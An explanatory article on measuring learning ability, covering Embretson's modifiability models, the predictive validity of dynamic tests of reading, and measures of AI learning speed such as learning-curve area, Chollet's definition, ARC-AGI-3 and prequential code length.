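P is the probability that a person gets a particular item right on the kth test. The item's difficulty, b, stays the same on every test. The person's initial ability is θ₁, and each of the terms θ₂ to θₖ, which Embretson calls modifiabilities, is the change in the person's ability since the previous test. The log-odds of a right answer are θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ − b.

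Performance on the first test depends only on θ₁. In Embretson's study of Air Force recruits, θ₂ was the change after practice with the wooden models, and θ₃ was the further change after the strategy lesson. A recruit's performance on the last test therefore depended on θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃.

The model can separate these only if it can distinguish a better learner from an easier test. Embretson therefore divided the recruits into three groups, which took the three versions of the test in different orders, so that some recruits took each version before the practice and others took it after. She also had to assume that an item's difficulty doesn't change. A lesson that made one type of item much easier than the rest would violate this assumption.

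Three people with the same modifiability can have quite different raw gains. Here, each has a modifiability of 1 and answers items of difficulty 0:

| Initial ability (θ₁) | Right answers before | Right answers after | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |

This resolves the paradox about unequal points if the model fits the data and we accept that equal changes in log-odds are equal amounts of learning. The second condition is a choice of scale, and test answers can't prove it is right.

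The reliability paradox also disappears, as Embretson explains. Scores on the second test depend on modifiability as well as initial ability, so if people differ in modifiability, the two tests should correlate less, even if both are good. But the model doesn't remove the error from people's answers. On a 24-item test like Embretson's, a single estimate of ability has a standard error of at least 0.41 in log-odds. The difference between two such estimates therefore has a standard error of at least 0.58, which is larger than the 0.40 change from 45% to 55% correct.

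The model removes only the part of the paradox about starting scores that comes from the raw scale, such as gains shrinking near the top. Bad luck on the first test still lowers the estimate of initial ability and raises the estimate of modifiability. Stevenson used models of the same family with 252 children and chose moderately difficult puzzles to avoid a ceiling effect. Children with lower initial scores improved more, but regression to the mean may explain some of that.

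The model ranks people similarly to raw scores. Embretson reports correlations of 0.994 between its estimates of initial ability and raw pretest scores, and 0.953 between its estimates of modifiability and raw gains. She thought that if everyone took the same items, the model would probably predict later learning little better than raw scores.

The model also cannot estimate the ability of someone who gets everything right or everything wrong, because the log-odds would be infinite. Because of these ceiling and floor effects, Embretson had to leave 78 of her 582 recruits (13%) out of her analysis of accuracy. She expected the model to do better with adaptive tests, which choose items to suit each person's ability and so measure people at the extremes more precisely.

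## Do learning scores predict later achievement better than ordinary tests?

Even a reliable learning score is of little use if it only repeats what ordinary tests already show. Supporters of dynamic tests claim that dynamic scores correlate more highly with later achievement than scores from static (ordinary) tests do. Separately, they claim that dynamic scores have incremental validity, meaning that they improve a prediction that already uses static scores.

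Ordinary tests already predict achievement well, so it is hard for learning scores to do better. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, a 2026 editorial by Meredith Frey and Christopher Niileksela, cites an analysis of 240 studies in which intelligence scores had an average correlation of 0.54 with school grades. In another study it cites, general ability at age 11 had a correlation of 0.81 with educational attainment at 16. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variance in achievement that the test scores account for, which is 29% in the first case and 66% in the second.

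How much a dynamic test adds depends on its overlap with the static test as well as on its own correlation with later achievement:

added variance = (d − s × o)² / (1 − o²)

Here, s is the static test's correlation with later achievement, d is the dynamic test's, and o is the correlation between the two tests. If both tests correlate at 0.50 with later achievement, the static test alone accounts for 25% of the variance in achievement.

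| Correlation between the two tests | Variance both tests account for | Added by the dynamic test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.60 | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.30 | 38.5% | 13.5% |

In all three rows, the dynamic test predicts no better than the static one but still adds to the prediction. Even a clearly worse dynamic test, with a correlation of only 0.30 with later achievement and 0.10 with the static test, would also add 6.3%. A dynamic test that predicts better than the static one must add at least a little. Incremental validity is therefore easier to establish than better prediction, and most of the favourable evidence is for incremental validity.

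### From Woodrow to Embretson

The first studies found no advantage for learning scores. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow studied improvement with practice in work published in 1938 and 1946. According to Embretson's summary, he found no sign that improvement reflected a general ability to learn or was related to learning in school. In 1961, Robert Stake fitted learning curves to people's performance and used the curvature as a measure of learning. Curvature correlated with school achievement but added no predictive power beyond ordinary aptitude tests.

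In two studies from the 1970s, learning scores matched achievement or teachers' ratings slightly better than ordinary test scores did. Babad and Budoff (1974) found that among pupils with low IQs, scores after training had a correlation of 0.35 with achievement, compared with 0.29 for scores before it, so the share of variance in achievement explained rose from about 8% to 12%. Carlson and Wiedl (1979) found that children's scores on Raven's matrices agreed better with teachers' ratings under the most elaborate of the study's dynamic procedures. Neither pair of researchers tested whether the difference could be due to chance, and Embretson notes that the samples were small.

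Embretson also thought that school grades were the wrong thing to predict, because they partly reflect what pupils knew before the course began and teachers' marking is partly subjective. A fair trial of a learning score should have people learn something new and measure how well they learn it.

Some of the Air Force recruits who had taken Embretson's cube-folding test therefore went on to a computerized course in electronics troubleshooting. Few knew anything about the subject beforehand. They learned to read diagrams of logic gates, which show when current will flow through a circuit. A simple version covered positive conditions, and a more complex one covered negations. Average accuracy rose from 77% to 95% over eight stages of the simple version, and from 75% to 83% over six stages of the complex one.

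Embretson then predicted each recruit's performance on the course from three scores. These were initial ability and two modifiabilities, which are the change in ability after practice with the wooden models and the change after the strategy lesson. The standardized weights below show how much each of the first two of these three scores contributed with the other scores held constant. The last column is approximated from Embretson's published weights and correlations.

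| What the scores predicted | Recruits | Weight of initial ability | Weight of change after practice | Correlation using all three scores | Added by the two change scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, simple version | 298 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 3–4% |
| Accuracy, complex version | 162 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Response time, simple version | 298 | −0.16 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 2% |
| Response time, complex version | 162 | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.26 | 4% |

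Among recruits of the same initial ability, those who improved more after practice learned the electronics more accurately and answered faster, which is why the weights for time are negative. The change in scores after the strategy lesson made no significant difference to any of these predictions. Embretson suggests that the lesson may have come too late, because the earlier practice had already raised scores considerably.

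These gains are real but modest. For accuracy on the simple version, the correlation rises from about 0.30, using initial ability alone, to 0.35. Embretson's figures also imply that ability after practice, without a separate measure of change, would have correlated at about 0.35 with accuracy on the simple version and 0.41 on the complex one. So a user who only wanted to predict success on this course could have tested the recruits once, after the practice, and done almost as well.

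### Reviews of many studies

Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of dynamic tests in 2008. According to Dixon and colleagues, they found that static and dynamic scores correlated similarly with later achievement, but that dynamic scores accounted for extra variance in reasoning, mathematics, reading, writing and awareness of speech sounds. Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2023), in *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills*, cite the same review as evidence that dynamic tests have "greater predictive validity". That phrase does not distinguish between correlating more strongly with later achievement and accounting for extra variance in it.

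Dixon and colleagues examined only whether dynamic tests improve predictions of reading beyond what static tests provide. They found 18 studies, published between 1992 and 2020, that followed children over time and used both kinds of test. The median sample was 120 children. Dynamic scores explained an additional 1% to 21% of the variance in later word-reading accuracy, and typically an additional 1% to 9% in reading fluency. Across studies that controlled for several static tests, the median increase was about 5%.

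Adding any score to a prediction, even random numbers, makes the prediction fit the sample it was built on slightly better. If static tests already account for 30% of the variance, random numbers will account for about another 2% on average in a sample of 38 children, the smallest in the review, but only about 0.6% in a sample of 120. A gain of 5% from learning scores is therefore probably more than noise in a typical study, though small studies can exaggerate it.

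The amount added also depends heavily on which static tests the researchers included. The highest figure in the review, 33.4%, comes from a study of 50 girls in Iran who were learning English. The researchers predicted the girls' reading comprehension about two and a half months later using a dynamic test of how words are built from smaller parts, after controlling for a static test of the same skill. In a study of 813 Chilean schoolchildren, a dynamic test of grammar added only 4–5% to a prediction that used earlier reading comprehension, and this gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included a test of nonverbal reasoning. A related study of 324 Chilean children found a contribution after controlling for both earlier reading comprehension and nonverbal reasoning.

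One of the toughest trials involved 318 American first-graders. The researchers controlled for letter naming, rapid naming, awareness of speech sounds, vocabulary, listening comprehension, reading fluency, IQ and attention. A dynamic test of reading nonsense words still added 1% to the prediction of reading comprehension measured more than a year later. This is good evidence that the test measured something the others missed, but 1% would rarely change a decision about a child.

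The advantage may also fade as children learn to read. In a Danish study of 160 children, a dynamic test of speech sounds in kindergarten added 7% to the prediction of word reading at the end of that year and 3% the following November. By the end of first grade, its contribution was no longer significant. Scores on a different Danish test predicted reading over a longer period. Children had up to 42 attempts to learn the made-up names of three cartoon animals, and were corrected when they made mistakes. Their scores added 6% to the prediction of how well they read nonsense words in fifth grade, even after the researchers controlled for their first-grade reading.

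### Is 0.57 a high correlation?

*Concurrent and predictive validity of dynamic assessments of word reading* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2022) combined 18 studies and found an average correlation of 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.64) between dynamic scores and later word reading. It included theses and other unpublished work, which Dixon and colleagues had not searched for thoroughly.

This shows that dynamic tests predict reading well, but the analysis contains no static tests to compare them with. Wood and colleagues' 2023 review cites earlier analyses in which static tests in kindergarten correlated with later reading at 0.42 to 0.43 for awareness of speech sounds, 0.50 to 0.52 for knowledge of letters, and 0.53 to 0.57 for reading words or nonsense words. The best static tests come close to the dynamic average, but the figures come from different children and different tests, so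 they can't show which kind predicts better.

They are more useful for estimating incremental validity. Wood and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.60 between dynamic and static tests of the same skill. If the static test has a correlation of 0.50 with later reading and the dynamic test 0.57, the formula above shows that the dynamic test explains an additional 11% of the variance in later reading. If both correlations are 0.57, it still adds 8%. These estimates are higher than the median of 5% in Dixon and colleagues' review, probably because they control for only one static test, while most researchers controlled for several.

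The 2023 review also compared types of dynamic test, using 192 correlations from 35 studies. Graduated prompts had an average correlation of 0.54 with word reading, compared with 0.36 for tests that teach and then retest. Wood and colleagues think the fixed hints may explain this, since teaching styles can vary more between examiners. But the comparison mixes reading tests taken later with reading tests taken at the same time, so it doesn't measure prediction alone. Graduated prompts may also have done better partly because the two formats tended to test different skills. In many of the teach-and-retest studies, children had to match new symbols to sounds. Tests of that skill had an average correlation of only 0.32 in either format, compared with 0.56 for tests of reading whole words.

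### Predicting from the whole learning curve

Denis Dumas and Daniel McNeish proposed a different kind of learning score in *Dynamic Measurement Modeling* (2017). They fit a learning curve to a person's scores on static tests taken over several years, then estimate the level at which the curve will flatten. They call this level the person's capacity. The tests include no teaching, because school provides it between tests.

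For someone who starts from zero, one suitable curve is:

score after t years = c × t / (t + h)

The capacity is c, and h is the number of years it takes to reach half of it. Here are two invented pupils, Clara with a capacity of 60 and an h of 1, and Dan with a capacity of 100 and an h of 3:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 30 | 40 | 48 | 60 |
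| Dan | 25 | 40 | 57 | 100 |

Clara starts faster than Dan, so she scores higher on a test after one year. They score the same on a static test at the end of the second year, but Dan will eventually do much better.

Capacity is hard to estimate early because it lies beyond any score observed so far. Suppose Dan had a lucky day at the end of the first year and scored 28 instead of 25. A curve through 28 and 40 levels off at 70, so an error of three points lowers his estimated capacity by 30. Real applications get steadier estimates by using more tests and the pattern across the whole group, but the estimates still depend on choosing the right curve.

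In *Estimating New Quantities from Longitudinal Test Scores* (2020), McNeish, Dumas and Kevin Grimm tried the method on verbal ability scores from 494 people, recorded between the ages of 3 and 72. They estimated each person's capacity from scores up to age 20, then used it to predict scores from age 34 onwards, which they had kept out of the model. Capacity accounted for 43% of the variance in the later scores, compared with 16% for ability estimates from a conventional model of the same early scores.

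If both figures describe the same adult scores, capacity must add at least 27 percentage points to the conventional estimates, because a prediction using both can't be less accurate than one using capacity alone. This is far more than the dynamic tests of reading added, and it supports the claim of a stronger correlation as well as incremental validity. But the evidence comes from one trial of one ability. The method also needs years of test scores, so it can't help a school that must soon decide how to teach a five-year-old. A child's curve reflects the teaching that child has had, and changing schools could change where it levels off.

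### Other explanations for the advantage

A score after teaching includes whatever the learner could already do, so it may predict well without measuring learning. Some of the reading results are consistent with this. In the 2023 review, dynamic tests with familiar letters had an average correlation of 0.59 with word reading, compared with 0.38 for those with new symbols. The difference narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if removing prior knowledge improved prediction.

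In a study of 275 Dutch schoolchildren, the children answered questions about a text and got a hint and a second try after each wrong answer. First-attempt scores predicted growth in reading comprehension, but second-attempt scores did not. Dixon and colleagues point out that the children got only one hint per question and that the follow-up was short.

The usual reply is to control for the score before teaching, as Embretson did. This works only as well as the first test measures ability. If it contains a lot of error, the test after teaching will improve the prediction simply by measuring the same ability again, and so would a longer static test. Suppose a static test has a correlation of 0.50 with later achievement. Doubling its length would have the following effect:

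| Reliability of the original test | Correlation after doubling the length | Added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 2.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 6.3% |

So more static testing, even with a mediocre test, could add as much to the prediction of later achievement as a typical dynamic test of reading does. Most of the dynamic tests in Dixon and colleagues' review took 15 to 20 minutes, long enough to ask many ordinary questions.

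Embretson considered whether a few more practice items would work as well as a dynamic test. In her 1987 study, practice alone produced about half as much improvement as the physical models. Her recruits had also answered 28 pretest items and 15 practice items before the second test, and she doubted that less practice would have the same effect. If people must answer all these items anyway, scoring the pretest separately takes no more of their time, and it lets users weight initial ability and improvement differently for different purposes. These are good reasons to keep both scores, but they don't show that adding teaching improves prediction more than an equal amount of extra testing would.

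The randomized Swiss trial of the FALT came closer to a fair comparison. Its dynamic scores correlated with grades no more strongly than the static scores did, which counts against the claim of a stronger correlation. The trial is weaker evidence on incremental validity, meaning whether dynamic scores improve a prediction based on static scores, because testing that requires both scores from the same children. The groups were also small enough, at about 90 children each, that correlations of 0.50 and 0.65 would not differ significantly.

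Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues raised a more theoretical objection in *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or g. Intelligence tests predict achievement largely because they measure g. The researchers combined 64 studies in which a total of almost 27,000 people took the same set of intelligence tests twice. Scores rose most on the tests that measured g least. After corrections for statistical artefacts, the correlation between a test's g loading (how strongly it reflects the general factor) and the average gain on it was −1.00. They concluded that the gains contained no g.

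This is a good argument against treating a higher score after practice as higher intelligence. It doesn't settle whether gains predict achievement, because the correlation compares tests rather than people. Even if everyone gains more on tests with low g loadings, the people who gain most could still learn most at school. Most of the data also came from retests without any teaching. If gains contain no g, anything they predict will be something an intelligence test misses, which is what incremental validity requires. Embretson's results show that this is possible, since improvement after practice was almost uncorrelated with initial ability (0.04) but still predicted how well recruits learned electronics.

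The last objection is that later achievement also depends on the teaching that follows the test. Someone who learns quickly from good teaching will not achieve much without it. A static score partly reflects the teaching and support a child has had so far, so when those conditions continue, it may predict achievement better than a measure of potential does. If the measure of potential predicts poorly for this reason, the school would be as much at fault as the test.

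For this reason, studies should judge dynamic tests most fairly when teaching follows the test. All the recruits included in Embretson's predictions later took the electronics course. Dixon and colleagues' review includes a study that followed 134 American first-graders for 14 weeks after they had made little progress with ordinary classroom teaching, and another that measured the progress of 55 Dutch children with dyslexia ten months after an intervention. In both studies, dynamic tests of reading new words improved the prediction.

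### Who benefits most?

Learning scores should have the largest advantage where static tests work badly, such as for beginners who nearly all score close to zero and for children who have had very different chances to learn.

Some evidence from beginners supports this. In a German study of 243 children, a test of learning new symbols helped predict reading fluency only among those who could not yet read. The fading advantage in the Danish study also fits, since static tests become more informative once children have had some lessons. However, Dixon and colleagues found fewer reports of scores clustering near zero than they expected. Many researchers did not publish the figures needed to check.

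The evidence on unequal schooling is limited. Douglas Petersen and Ronald Gillam tested 63 Spanish–English bilingual children who were at risk of reading difficulties. In kindergarten, the children spent about five minutes learning to read nonsense words. Their scores had a correlation of 0.51 with word reading in first grade, accounting for about a quarter of the variance. This is impressive for such a short test, but the researchers didn't include any ordinary tests in their prediction, so we can't tell whether the learning test predicted better than those tests or added anything to them.

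Wood and colleagues found almost identical average correlations for monolingual children (0.57), bilingual children (0.56) and mixed groups (0.58), although only two studies were entirely bilingual. This suggests that dynamic tests work about equally well across these groups. The analysis didn't measure how much worse static tests do, so it can't show whether dynamic tests have a special advantage for bilingual children. None of the 18 studies in Dixon and colleagues' review set out to compare the added value of dynamic tests for bilingual and monolingual children, or for richer and poorer ones.

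The best direct evidence comes from later work by Petersen and colleagues, who followed children from kindergarten to fifth grade and tried to identify those who would have reading difficulties. Static tests missed especially many of the Hispanic children who went on to have difficulties, and adding a dynamic test helped more in that group than among white children. In the Swiss trial, the tablet version of the FALT also had an advantage over the static test when the researchers left out children with high grades. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* describes this analysis as exploratory, so the result is not firm, but it is a reason to run another trial with weaker pupils.

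In their 2026 editorial, Frey and Niileksela conclude that there is some evidence that dynamic tests can predict outcomes, but less that using them leads to better decisions. They think researchers still need to find out whether knowing how much support a pupil needs improves predictions of grades, test scores, high school graduation or degree completion. They also want to know whether a pupil's difficulty in learning during the test can help teachers choose a better way to teach them.

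## How can an AI system's learning speed be put into a number?

Because researchers can restart an AI system, they can teach it with one example, then two, then four, and plot its learning curve. But comparing two systems usually requires one number for each, and researchers can get that number from the curve in many ways. The method they choose can affect which system looks like the faster learner.

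### Two models and six scores

Suppose two invented models take the same test after seeing different numbers of worked examples:

| Examples seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 40 | 50 | 58 | 64 | 68 | 70 |
| Model B's score | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 72 | 85 |

There are several reasonable ways to say how fast each one learned:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better result |
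|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to reach 60 | 4 | 8 | A |
| Examples needed to reach 70 | 16 | 8 | B |
| Examples needed for half of its own gain | 2 | 4 | A |
| Final gain | 30 points | 75 points | B |
| Share of the possible gain, up to 100 | 50% | 83% | B |
| Average slope, in points per example | 1.9 | 4.7 | B |
| Average score over the whole curve | 64.8 | 63.4 | A |

A reaches 60 first largely because it starts only 20 points away, while B starts 50 points away. A also reaches half of its own gain sooner, but that half is only 15 points. B has gained at least as many points as A at every stage, so how soon a model reaches half of its own gain describes the shape of its curve, not how much it learned. Someone who needs a score of 60 and has four examples should use A, and someone with sixteen examples should use B.

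The average score in the last row is the area under the learning curve divided by its length. *DARE* (2026), which uses this measure to compare ways of training language models, points out that either a slow start or an early plateau lowers it. A plateaus early and B starts slowly, and their averages are almost equal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training AI systems by trial and error, therefore recommends reporting the curve itself along with the area and the time to reach a threshold.

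The area also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis, the stretch from 8 to 16 examples takes up half the width. If every step in the table has the same width instead, the early scores count for more, and the averages become 59.0 for A and 45.9 for B. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, used a logarithmic axis because performance changed most when there were few examples. They also rescaled the scores so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the highest it could be expected to reach. If we rescale A and B this way, with 100 as the ceiling, B scores higher than A on both axes (0.59 to 0.41 on the linear axis and 0.40 to 0.32 on the equal-step axis).

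Benchmarks treat learning speed differently. *EvaLearn* has five measures, including the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores. *BabyTheorist* (2026), which tests whether systems can work out rules by observation, ranks them by how much they eventually solve and uses early learning only to break ties.

### The unit, the starting point and the ceiling

The figures above all measure learning speed in examples, but it can also be measured in time. If A takes three minutes per example and B takes one, A needs 12 minutes to reach 60 and B needs only 8, so B learns faster by this measure. Measuring by cost could also change the order if the price per example differs between them.

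Developers often care more about training steps, since these use expensive computer time. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models a preparatory stage of training before the main one. On average, each preparatory step saved about 15 steps of main training, and the total number of steps fell by 29%. The saving in hours could differ if preparatory and main steps take different amounts of time.

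The unit can also be a single mention of a fact. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight language models on the same Wikipedia text. For each fact they tested, they counted the sentences that named both of its parts, such as a country and its capital. They then fitted this curve:

chance of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of mentions and α is the model's learning speed, which ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. The curve gives every model a 12% chance of being right about a fact the text never mentions. After 100 mentions, the chance is 40% for the slowest model and 49% for the fastest. The count of mentions is rough, because a sentence can name a country and its capital without showing how they are related.

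The starting point is usually the score with no examples, but this may understate what a model already knows. If model B knew many of the answers but wrote them in the wrong format, the first example would raise its score without teaching it anything about the subject. If a line of instructions about the format would have raised B's first score from 10 to 30, its gain measured from there would be 55 points instead of 75.

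A ceiling of 100 makes sense only if a perfect score is possible. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, the real ceiling is about 90, and A's share of the possible gain rises from 50% to 60%. Je and Raffel used human performance as the ceiling, or the model's own best score if that was higher.

### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure that takes account of what a system knows at the start. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving aside some averaging, each task contributes

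value of the task × skill reached × GD / (P + E)

P stands for priors, E for experience and GD for generalisation difficulty. Chollet defines all three by the lengths of computer programs, starting from the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- P is the fraction of this program that the system's initial state already supplies.
- E is the amount of relevant new information in the training data, divided by the program's length.
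- GD is the fraction of the program that would still be missing if we had both the initial system and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training data. It is high when the test differs a lot from the practice.

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The system starts with 400 bits' worth of it, the training data supply another 400, and 200 are still missing. Then P and E are both 0.4, GD is 0.2, and GD / (P + E) is 0.25. A slower learner might need to receive the same information twice to absorb it, which would raise E to 0.8 and lower the ratio to about 0.17. The full definition averages the ratio over the possible courses of training in which the system reaches the required skill, and then over all the tasks.

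A system scores high on this measure if it becomes good at unfamiliar tasks from little knowledge and little practice. A system that could do a task before training scores low on it, because GD is then close to zero. The measure ignores computing power, time, energy and risk, although Chollet suggests that other researchers could add them.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Chollet proposes using approximations. Measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is also impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, by how much experience each needs to reach a level of skill that all of them can reach.

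Chollet's ARC tests are designed to meet these conditions with puzzles that require only very basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry. In the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the system plays simple games without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. As *Schema* (2026) explains, the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit. Later levels also count for more.

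Counting actions against a system's score prevents it from doing well by trying everything. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the penalty also applies to exploratory actions, which may be how the system learns the rules. Reasoning steps don't count as actions, so a system can think for an hour between moves without lowering its score.

The score measures learning only if the game is new to the system. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that developers' training data covered the two earlier versions too well. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched each number to its standard colour in the puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

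### Counting bits

Another family of measures uses the model's predictions. Suppose a model answers a series of questions and sees the right answer after each one. Before seeing it, the model assigns a probability to every option. If it gave the right answer a probability of p, the cost of that question is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, 1/2 costs 1 bit, and certainty costs nothing. The total cost is the prequential, or online, code length:

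L = −[log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ]

Each p is the probability that the model assigned to the right answer after learning from all the earlier questions. Researchers call the total a code length because it is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has the questions and an identical copy of the untrained model. Both copies learn from each answer after it is sent, so they stay identical and nobody has to send the weights.

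Here are four invented models answering four questions with eight options each:

| Model | Cost of each question, in bits | Code length | Excess over the final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses throughout | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Learns slowly | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Learns fast | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Already knows the subject | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |

The code length is the area under a learning curve with prediction error on the vertical axis, so it measures prior knowledge and learning together. It correctly ranks the fast learner ahead of the slow one, but it ranks best the model that learned nothing, because that model already knew the subject.

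*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied the method to neural networks. Guessing the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits takes 199,000 bits, while the paper's best network needed 4,100. If the labels are random, no method can do noticeably better than guessing, so a network gets no credit for memorising them. However, a bad start affects the total for a long time. On a set of small photographs, one network was predicting better than chance after 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for its early mistakes.

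The last column of the table separates learning from knowledge by subtracting what the answers would have cost at the model's final rate. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define their measure in this way, taking the final rate from the trained model's performance on new test data:

excess description length = code length − n × average cost per question after training

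This is roughly how much useful information the model took from its training data. Blier and Ollivier suggested that such a difference shows how much information the trained weights contain. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved a version of this, in which a closely related quantity sets an upper limit on the length of a description of the weights.

The excess indicates speed only when read alongside the improvement, because it is zero both for the model that only guessed and for the one that already knew the subject. The slow and fast learners both went from 3 bits per question to 1, but the fast one had an excess of 2 bits and the slow one had 5. Donoway and colleagues want to use this to tell elicitation from teaching, since a model that already has an ability should need little information to start showing it. They recommend scoring only the part of the output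 that contains the answer, because otherwise learning the format looks like learning the subject.

### Setting a target first

The code length also depends on how many questions there are, and so does the ranking it produces. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, avoid this by choosing a target error, ε, before the test. They propose two measures. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the learner gets its expected error down to ε. The surplus description length is the area between the learning curve and ε:

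surplus description length = sum, over all numbers of examples, of (error − ε) wherever the error is above ε

In the table of four models, a target of 1 bit per question gives the fast learner a surplus of 2 bits and the slow learner 5. The model that already knows the subject has a surplus of zero. The guesser's surplus keeps growing by 2 bits with every question.

The researchers tested these measures by training small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks received the digits in one of three forms: raw pixels, features from a network trained on photographs, or a compressed version learned from the digits themselves. The compressed version had the lowest error with 60 examples (0.70, compared with 0.88 for the photograph features), but the highest with 31,936 (0.13, compared with 0.05). To reach an error of 0.1, the photograph features needed 3,395 examples and the raw pixels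 needed all 31,936, while the compressed version never reached it. A researcher with only 60 examples would have had to report "more than 60" for all three. Ranking them by their error at that point would have wrongly put the compressed version first.

Sample complexity is easy to understand and works with ordinary test scores as well as prediction error. It has the same weakness as counting the examples A and B needed to reach 60, because the ranking depends on the target and anything a model learns after reaching it doesn't count. Unlike sample complexity, the surplus also records how far the model was from the target before reaching it. Whitney and colleagues suggest basing the target on the intended use where possible. For example, if recognising objects 80% of the time is good enough, the target would be 80%.

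### What earlier training is worth

Earlier training can greatly reduce the amount of data a language model needs to learn something new. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this saving in models trained on English text and then fine-tuned on Python code. Their measure, effective data transferred, is the amount of extra Python that an untrained model of the same size would have needed to do equally well. For a model with 40 million parameters (adjustable weights) fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it was about 300 million characters, or 1,000 times the Python the model saw.

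When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple formula:

effective data transferred = 19,000 × D^0.18 × N^0.38

D is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. With ten times as much Python, the earlier training is worth about 1.5 times as much in total, but only about 15% as much per character of Python. When Python was plentiful, some small models first trained on English never did as well as models trained only on Python.

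The measure gives a high score to a model whose earlier training lets it learn new material from less data. It doesn't distinguish a model that learns Python quickly from one that has already been trained on some. The English training text probably contained a little Python, so Hernandez and colleagues checked whether that explained their results. Without fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well on Python as if 0.3% of the text had been Python. If stray Python were the explanation, deliberately adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective data. The effective data increased 4.5 times, so they concluded that most of the benefit had come from English.

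### Measuring a closed model

Many companies keep their models' weights private, so outsiders can only send these closed models inputs and read the outputs. Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service. This rules out several of the measures:

| Measure | What the tester needs | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, slope, area, or examples needed to reach a score | The model's answers, and a way to give it examples | Yes |
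| Actions compared with people | A way for the model to play the games | Yes |
| Learning per mention of a fact | The training data | No |
| Chollet's definition | The shortest programs and the system's initial state | No, and not with an open model either |
| Code length, surplus and excess description length | The probability given to each right answer | Only if the company reveals it |
| Effective data transferred | An untrained model of the same size and design | No |

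When learning speed is measured by fine-tuning, the result depends on the training method as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. A high rate may produce a better final model but worse predictions early on, which changes the excess description length. They recommend using the same method for every model in a comparison. Outsiders can't be sure of this if each company's service chooses its own settings, so a model that seems to learn slowly may only have been trained badly.

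## How well do language models learn from what is in their context?

Researchers test in-context learning by putting a lesson in a model's input and scoring the answers that follow. The lesson may be a set of solved problems, a manual, or a record of the model's own attempts. Most published scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. The scores are therefore better evidence about the tests than about what AI can do now.

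### Seven problems in a row

*EvaLearn*, from May 2025, contains 648 problems arranged in 182 sequences of seven. Each sequence covers one of six types of task: summarising, classifying, extracting information, or logical, mathematical or sequential reasoning. In one sequence, for example, the problems are sliding-tile puzzles with different grids, symbols and starting positions. The model works through the problems in order, and its context for each new one includes the earlier problems, its own answers, and feedback from GPT-4o, which marks the answers against criteria written by people.

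Suppose a model gets the third, fifth, sixth and seventh problems right and the others wrong. *EvaLearn*'s five measures would come out like this:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all problems solved | 57% |
| Slope | Steepness of a straight line fitted to accuracy at each position | 18 points per problem |
| First success | Position of the first right answer (8 if there is none) | 3 |
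| Longest run | Most right answers in a row | 3 |
| Accuracy after warm-up | Share solved after leaving out the first few problems (three here) | 75% |

*EvaLearn* averages these over all sequences and fits the line to the average accuracy at each position. Only the slope describes change, so a model that could already solve all seven problems would get the best possible result on the other four measures without learning anything.

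To see whether the feedback helped, the researchers also gave each model the problems separately, with no feedback:

| Model | Separate problems | In sequence, with feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 64.8% | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4% | 35.6% | +7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 31.2% | 37.4% | +6.2 |
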